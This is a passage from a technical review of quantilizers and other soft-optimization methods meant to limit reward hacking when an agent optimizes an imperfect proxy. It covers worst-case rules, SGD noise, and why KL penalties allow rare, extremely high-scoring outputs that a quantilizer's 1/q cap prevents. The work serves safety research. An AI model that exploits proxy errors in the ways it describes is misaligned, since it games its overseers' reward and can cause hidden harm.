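Both quantilizers beat the maximizer, though an agent with correct beliefs would get about 1.0 by maximizing. The result depends on the mistakes being rare. If the agent made the same mistake about 200 of the actions, the maximizer would get about 0.87, the 0.01-quantilizer 0.65 and the 0.1-quantilizer 0.39. The agent would then be wrong about all the best-looking actions, but it would inflate their forecasts by the same factor, so the one with the highest forecast would still be the best of them.

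Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a remedy he calls "chill optimization", which doesn't need k. The designer lets the agent maximize the best available proxy, stops it when things start getting worse, then looks for a better proxy. As Neth admits, this requires somebody to notice that true utility is falling, which is hard if the harm is delayed or difficult to measure. It also requires an agent that lets people switch it off.

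### Choosing q from the proxy's reliability

Before the camp, Jeremy Gillen had proposed a more general way to set the amount of optimization. His agent has a belief φ̃ about the true utility of each policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a generalization bound B. In machine learning, a generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's average error on new data of the same kind as its training data, and designers can get one by testing the model on examples they held back. Gillen measures error by −log φ̃(V), which is large when the true value is one that the agent thought unlikely. His rule then works as follows:

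1. Take any candidate distribution over policies, and find the q for which it makes no policy more than 1/q times as likely as under γ.
2. Work out how large the average error could be under this distribution. As with quantilizers, it can grow by a factor of at most 1/q, once a constant has been added to make every error non-negative. (Gillen's formula for this constant has the wrong sign, which is easy to fix.)
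3. Consider every utility function that keeps the average error within this limit, and find the one that gives the candidate the lowest average utility.
4. Choose the candidate for which this worst case is best.

Optimizing harder lowers q, which allows more utility functions and so makes the worst case worse. The rule stops at the point where this harm outweighs the gain from optimizing harder. In Gillen's toy examples, the result often looked like a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excluded the policies with the highest estimates because those estimates were too noisy.

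One commenter pointed out that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem, so this optimality matters only if designers face that problem. Gillen agreed and argued that limiting selection for upward errors is the right problem. Another commenter worried that people would always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Gillen thought the temptation might be weaker if q came from a theory instead of somebody's judgment.

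*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a similar worst-case rule for reinforcement learning. It assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a known correlation r under a reference policy, where r plays the role of γ, and trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The paper's guarantee also applies to quantilizers. By this reference's calculation, if the proxy is normally distributed and r = 0.9, a 0.1-quantilizer beats the reference policy by at least 0.52 standard deviations of true reward, but a 0.01-quantilizer could do 1.78 standard deviations worse than the reference policy.

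Liu and colleagues compared their method in five environments with an earlier one that penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their method had better worst-case rewards, which is unsurprising because it optimizes the worst case. The more informative result is that it also had higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sharpens the contrast between hard and soft optimization. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. If the agent is constrained enough, some much less detailed proxy improves on present-day performance, but the designer would have to find it.

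### When imitation or maximization does better

Ryan Carey's analysis shows that the best strategy depends on what the designer knows about the error. His designer knows only that the part of true utility missing from the proxy averages at least −k under γ. This is weaker than a limit on the average *absolute* error, because large benefits in the missing part can cancel out large harms. If the missing part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation keeps a guarantee, as described earlier. A limit on the average absolute error rules out this cancellation, so the k/q guarantee holds even when the missing part is unbounded.

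Maximization can be the best choice if hidden harms are at most c and hidden benefits are unlimited. Any strategy then loses at most c, so the designer may as well take the action with the highest proxy utility. If that action scores 1.0 and c is 0.3, maximizing guarantees 0.7, while imitation with a proxy average of 0.5 and k = 0.01 guarantees 0.49. With c = 0.6, maximizing guarantees only 0.4, and imitation is better. Quantilizing isn't a useful compromise here, because every action it keeps could have a hidden harm of c, offset in the average under γ by hidden benefits among the actions it discards.

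In Taylor's original setting, where hidden effects can only be harmful, the choice between imitating, quantilizing and maximizing depends on how quickly proxy utility rises as q falls. If all actions have nearly the same proxy utility, imitation is best because optimizing adds risk for almost no gain. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximize over the actions with nonzero probability under γ. For any larger k, the possible loss k/q grows without limit as q approaches zero, so pure maximization has no useful guarantee unless proxy utility grows at least as fast. Quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions are much better than average, because the agent can find them without optimizing very hard.

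## The report's results on quantilizers and gradient descent

Fischer and colleagues look at soft optimizers because an optimizer's beliefs can be wrong, and the last part of their report covers two of them. They rewrite the definition of the quantilizer and argue that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is already a soft optimizer.

### Defining the quantilizer by a threshold

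In Taylor's version, the actions lie along a line from 0 to 1, ordered from worst to best, and each takes up a length equal to its probability under γ. The quantilizer picks a random point between 1 − q and 1 and takes the action at that point.

Fischer and colleagues find this ordering awkward and hard to extend to continuous spaces. They replace proxy utility with a loss, which is low for good options, and proceed as follows:

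1. For each threshold t, find the probability under γ of the options with a loss of at most t.
2. Take the highest t for which this probability doesn't exceed q. (Strictly, this is a supremum, a limit that t may approach without reaching.)
3. Sample from γ, restricted to the options with a loss of at most that threshold.

The team thinks this is more intuitive "while having the same properties as the original formulation". That's true if losses vary continuously, but not in general. For example, if four equally likely actions have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and q = 0.3, then for any threshold from 1 to just below 2, the set contains only the best action and has a probability of 0.25. The supremum is therefore 2. But at exactly 2 the set also includes the second action, which raises the set's probability to 0.5.

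| | Best action | Second action | Average loss | Largest increase over γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's ordering | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 3.33 times |
| Threshold set | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 times |

Taylor's cost bound still holds, because the threshold set always has a probability of at least q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under γ. The other half of Taylor's result, that no strategy under the same cap gets more proxy utility, fails here because Taylor's own version gets more.

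The gap can be much larger when many options share the same loss. Suppose 1% of the options succeed, with a loss of 0, and the rest fail, with a loss of 1. Taylor's 0.1-quantilizer succeeds 10% of the time. The team's definition sets the threshold at 1, which every option meets, so its 0.1-quantilizer is the same as γ and succeeds 1% of the time.

The fix is to split the options at the boundary. Carey also defines quantilizers with a threshold, but gives the action at the threshold only the probability left over from better actions. This definition reproduces Taylor's numbers in the table.

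The team's formula for the sampling probabilities also contains a slip. It divides by the probability of the whole space, which is 1, instead of the probability of the threshold set, so the probabilities in the example with four actions would add up to 0.5. The intended meaning is clear from the surrounding text. The heading of this part mentions a "proof", but the text doesn't give one, and the claim about equal properties needed it.

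### Quantilizers in many dimensions

The threshold version makes the geometry easier to see. Suppose each option is a point in d-dimensional space and the loss is quadratic around its minimum. The options with loss below a threshold t then fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to t^(d/2). If γ is roughly uniform there, the share of the sampled set with loss below (1 − x)t is about (1 − x)^(d/2).

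The share of the set with a loss more than 1% below the threshold is 99% in two dimensions, but only 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, in 1,000 dimensions. In the 1,000-dimensional case, the quantilizer can return any option in the set, including the minimum, but it almost always returns one whose loss is close to the threshold.

The team doesn't take this further, but the same formula implies that lowering q barely moves the threshold, because volume grows so quickly with t. Suppose γ is uniform over all options with a loss of up to 100, again in 1,000 dimensions. Imitating γ gives an average loss of 99.8. By this reference's calculation, a 0.01-quantilizer only reduces that to 98.9, while its expected cost can be 100 times that of γ. Getting the threshold down to 50 would take a q of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which would make the cost bound worthless.

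How much this result matters depends on whether real choices fit the model, and the team doubts that actions should be modeled as points in such a space at all. A base distribution taken from human behavior is also far from uniform, and may give good options a reasonable probability.

### Gradient descent as a soft optimizer

The geometric picture fits neural networks better, because a network really is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its parameters. Training looks for parameters θ with a low loss. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of S training examples, estimates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

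new θ = old θ − ε × (average gradient over the batch).

The step size ε is constant here. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the parameters never settle at the minimum. They keep bouncing around it, and the team wants to know how far away they stay. The argument uses four approximations:

- The error in the gradient follows a normal distribution with covariance C/S, where C is the covariance for a single example.
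- The steps are small enough to treat the updates as continuous motion.
- Near the minimum, the loss is quadratic, with curvature given by a matrix H (the Hessian).
- C stays the same throughout that region.

The team calls the result standard. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, made the same four assumptions. Under them, the parameters follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which describes something like a weight on a spring that is constantly being jostled. The slope of the loss pulls θ back towards the minimum, more strongly the further away it is, while the noise keeps knocking it about. In the long run θ follows a normal distribution centered on the minimum, and its covariance M solves

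HM + MH = (ε/S) C.

Fischer and colleagues misprint this equation with 1/ε in place of ε, which would make smaller steps produce a wider spread. Their conclusion in words is right: the covariance is proportional to the step size and inversely proportional to the batch size. A case with one parameter confirms the correction. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) contains an exact formula for it, without the continuous-motion approximation. According to *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, the long-run variance with curvature h and noise variance σ² is εσ²/(h(2 − εh)). If h and σ² are both 1 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 0.053. The corrected equation gives 0.05 and the misprinted one gives 5. (The team's formula for the normal density also lacks a factor of ½ in the exponent, which would halve the covariance.)

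The corrected equation also determines how soft this optimizer is, meaning how far its average loss stays above the minimum. By this reference's calculation, the excess is ε/(4S) times the noise variance summed over all parameters, so halving the step size or doubling the batch size halves the excess.

With many parameters, θ also concentrates in a shell. The quantity θᵀM⁻¹θ, the squared distance from the minimum adjusted for the spread in each direction, has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). That is 1,000 ± 45 for 1,000 parameters, and a million ± about 1,400 for a million. So SGD rarely gets very near the minimum, even though the probability density is highest there, because so little of the space is near it. The relative distance to the shell is inversely proportional to √d, not to d as the team writes. Their upper limit on the probability of being a given fraction away from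 the shell is inversely proportional to d.

### How realistic is this picture of SGD?

The normal approximation is sound in simple cases. Seo (2026) proves in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* that, after rescaling, the distance between the true long-run distribution and the normal one is at most proportional to √ε. The proof covers bounded noise, which may be correlated from one step to the next, and smooth, strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum.

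Neural networks don't have such simple losses. Mandt and colleagues expect their assumptions to fail early in training and to hold roughly once SGD is near a local minimum. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) cites evidence that the assumptions about the noise and the loss often fail for two image-recognition networks. Several studies cited in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) observed heavy-tailed noise. If the noise has infinite variance, C doesn't exist and the covariance equation has no meaning.

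The team admits that people rarely use SGD with a constant step size, and usually use variants such as Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, and change the step size on a schedule. The team conjectures that the same proportionalities hold in these cases. If so, a schedule that shrinks the steps towards zero would remove most of the softness by the end of training.

### Does noisy training protect against a bad proxy?

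Fischer and colleagues conclude that soft optimizers are already in constant use. That's fair under a loose definition, since SGD stops short of the minimum. But SGD has no guarantee like Taylor's for quantilizers, which depends on a trusted base distribution γ and a limit on how much more likely any action can become than it is under γ.

SGD's noise is centered on the minimum of its training loss, so if that loss is a bad proxy, the noise spreads the parameters around a bad solution. In Carey's car game, small random changes to the maximizer's parameters would probably make the car park on the right-hand hill in slightly different ways.

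Using the distribution of the random initial parameters as γ doesn't rescue the guarantee. Suppose each parameter has a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training and ends with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the minimum. With 1,000 parameters, the probability density at the minimum is then at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times what it was under γ, so the guarantee's bound is too loose to be useful. Also, a network with random parameters is harmless mostly because it can't do anything.

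The randomness also ends with training. A designer deploys one set of parameters, and the resulting model might search for the highest proxy value in every decision it makes. The quantilizer was safer because it stayed close to trusted behavior, which a small amount of leftover loss does not ensure.

### KL penalties and the 1/q cap

Language model developers do have a common method for staying close to trusted behavior. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model is trained to score highly on it. Because the reward model is a proxy, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. The original model serves as γ. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) weighted by the new probabilities.

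In 2024, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, whose earlier theorem the team had cited, published *Catastrophic Goodhart* with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under γ, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy value and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from γ. If true utility is light-tailed, such policies end up no better than γ on average.

A policy can raise its average proxy value with little KL divergence from γ by occasionally producing an output that scores extremely high. Suppose the probability under γ of a proxy value above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, so the average is 1.5. Outputs scoring above 10,000 then have a probability of 1 in a trillion. A policy that produces them one time in 1,000, and otherwise behaves like γ, raises the average by about 15. By this reference's calculation, its KL divergence from γ is only about 0.02. Producing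 outputs that score above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003.

A quantilizer can't do this. The first of those policies makes the extreme outputs a billion times as likely, but a 0.01-quantilizer can make them at most 100 times as likely. If each one does a million dollars of damage, the expected damage per output is:

| Strategy | Expected damage |
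|---|---|
| Imitate γ | $0.000001 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | at most $0.0001 |
| The policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 | $1,000 |

The KL penalty doesn't guard against the danger because it averages the logarithms of the ratios, so a tiny probability can grow by a huge factor and add almost nothing to the penalty. The cap applies to every ratio separately, which also limits the KL divergence to at most ln(1/q), but a limit on the KL divergence doesn't cap the individual ratios.

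The cap limits harm but doesn't ensure any benefit. A quantilizer selects actions with a proxy value above some threshold, so Thomas and Kwa's earlier theorem applies to it. When errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, a quantilizer with a tiny q gains almost nothing, and the tiny q also removes most of its protection.

It isn't clear that real reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 outputs from a language model, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring strings, but the language model was so unlikely to write the best one that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.02. However, they couldn't rule out that a stronger search would find something worse, and they expected errors to depend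 on true utility in practice, in which case light tails aren't enough. Their theorem shows only that bad policies with low penalties exist, and whether training finds one depends on how it proceeds.

### What the team members did next

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, considers a different danger, an untrustworthy optimizer. The optimizer finds options with impressively low losses, but among the many that are good enough, it might choose one that serves some other purpose. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random within its set, but that requires a way to sample from the set. Fischer's method is meant to get a good-enough output even when the only tool is the untrusted optimizer. Kolb commented on a draft of the paper.

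The team reported that it was still working on empirical evaluations of soft optimization. For the 2025 camp, Kolb proposed such a project, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, which would build quantilization into deep reinforcement learning. The agent would sample whole trajectories (sequences of actions and their results) from a reference policy, conditional on the total reward being at least some threshold. Kolb calls this a "slightly restrictive" version of quantilization. That description is more accurate than the earlier claim that the two methods have the same properties.

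A hard threshold is difficult to train with because every trajectory below it gets a weight of zero, so the agent has no signal about how to improve. Kolb would replace it with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. The algorithm can then stay close to soft Q-learning, an existing algorithm, with the total reward smoothly capped at the threshold. As the curve gets steeper, the method approaches a quantilizer. If the threshold is far above any reward the agent can reach, it becomes the usual method with a KL penalty.

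Although the proposal doesn't say so explicitly, the smooth version keeps a cap like Taylor's on how much more likely any trajectory can become. Each trajectory's new probability is its old one times a weight of at most 1, divided by the average weight under the reference policy. If that average is 0.1, no trajectory becomes more than 10 times as likely. Because the cap applies to whole trajectories, it doesn't compound with each decision.

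All of this assumes that the agent's actions fully determine what happens. If outcomes are partly random, an agent that conditions on a high reward may act as if it will be lucky. Kolb notes that soft Q-learning has a correction for this, but thinks quantilization would ideally need more. The agent also has to remember how much reward it has collected, since that determines how much more it needs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, an earlier theoretical paper, gives some encouragement. It describes an efficient algorithm for quantilizing over many steps in environments with finitely many states, though not in the large environments that deep learning handles.

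Kolb planned to add loopholes to standard reinforcement learning environments, or to train small language models on a reward model and judge them with a larger one. The baseline would be the usual method with a KL penalty. Kolb thought the work had a decent chance of leading to an academic paper, but a search made for this reference found only the proposal.

The search also found no work from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests a quantilizer. *MONA* (2025) lists quantilization among the known ways to stop agents from exploiting errors in their rewards, but the paper is about a different remedy. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

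The closest recent work is about choosing among several answers from a language model. The usual method, best-of-n, generates n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a randomized version. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, the average error of the answer chosen by best-of-n grows without limit as n increases. With the randomized method, the average error levels off at the variance of the errors divided by a noise setting σ. For errors with a standard deviation of 1 and σ = 2, the limit is 0.5.

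*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reports experiments with another softened method, which combines the language model's own probabilities with scores from several reward models. The method uses a small set of answers with trustworthy scores to decide how much weight to give each of these sources. It kept improving as the number of samples grew, and it beat best-of-n with various reward models. This is some evidence that softer selection helps with imperfect rewards, but the extra information about which rewards to trust may explain part of the improvement.
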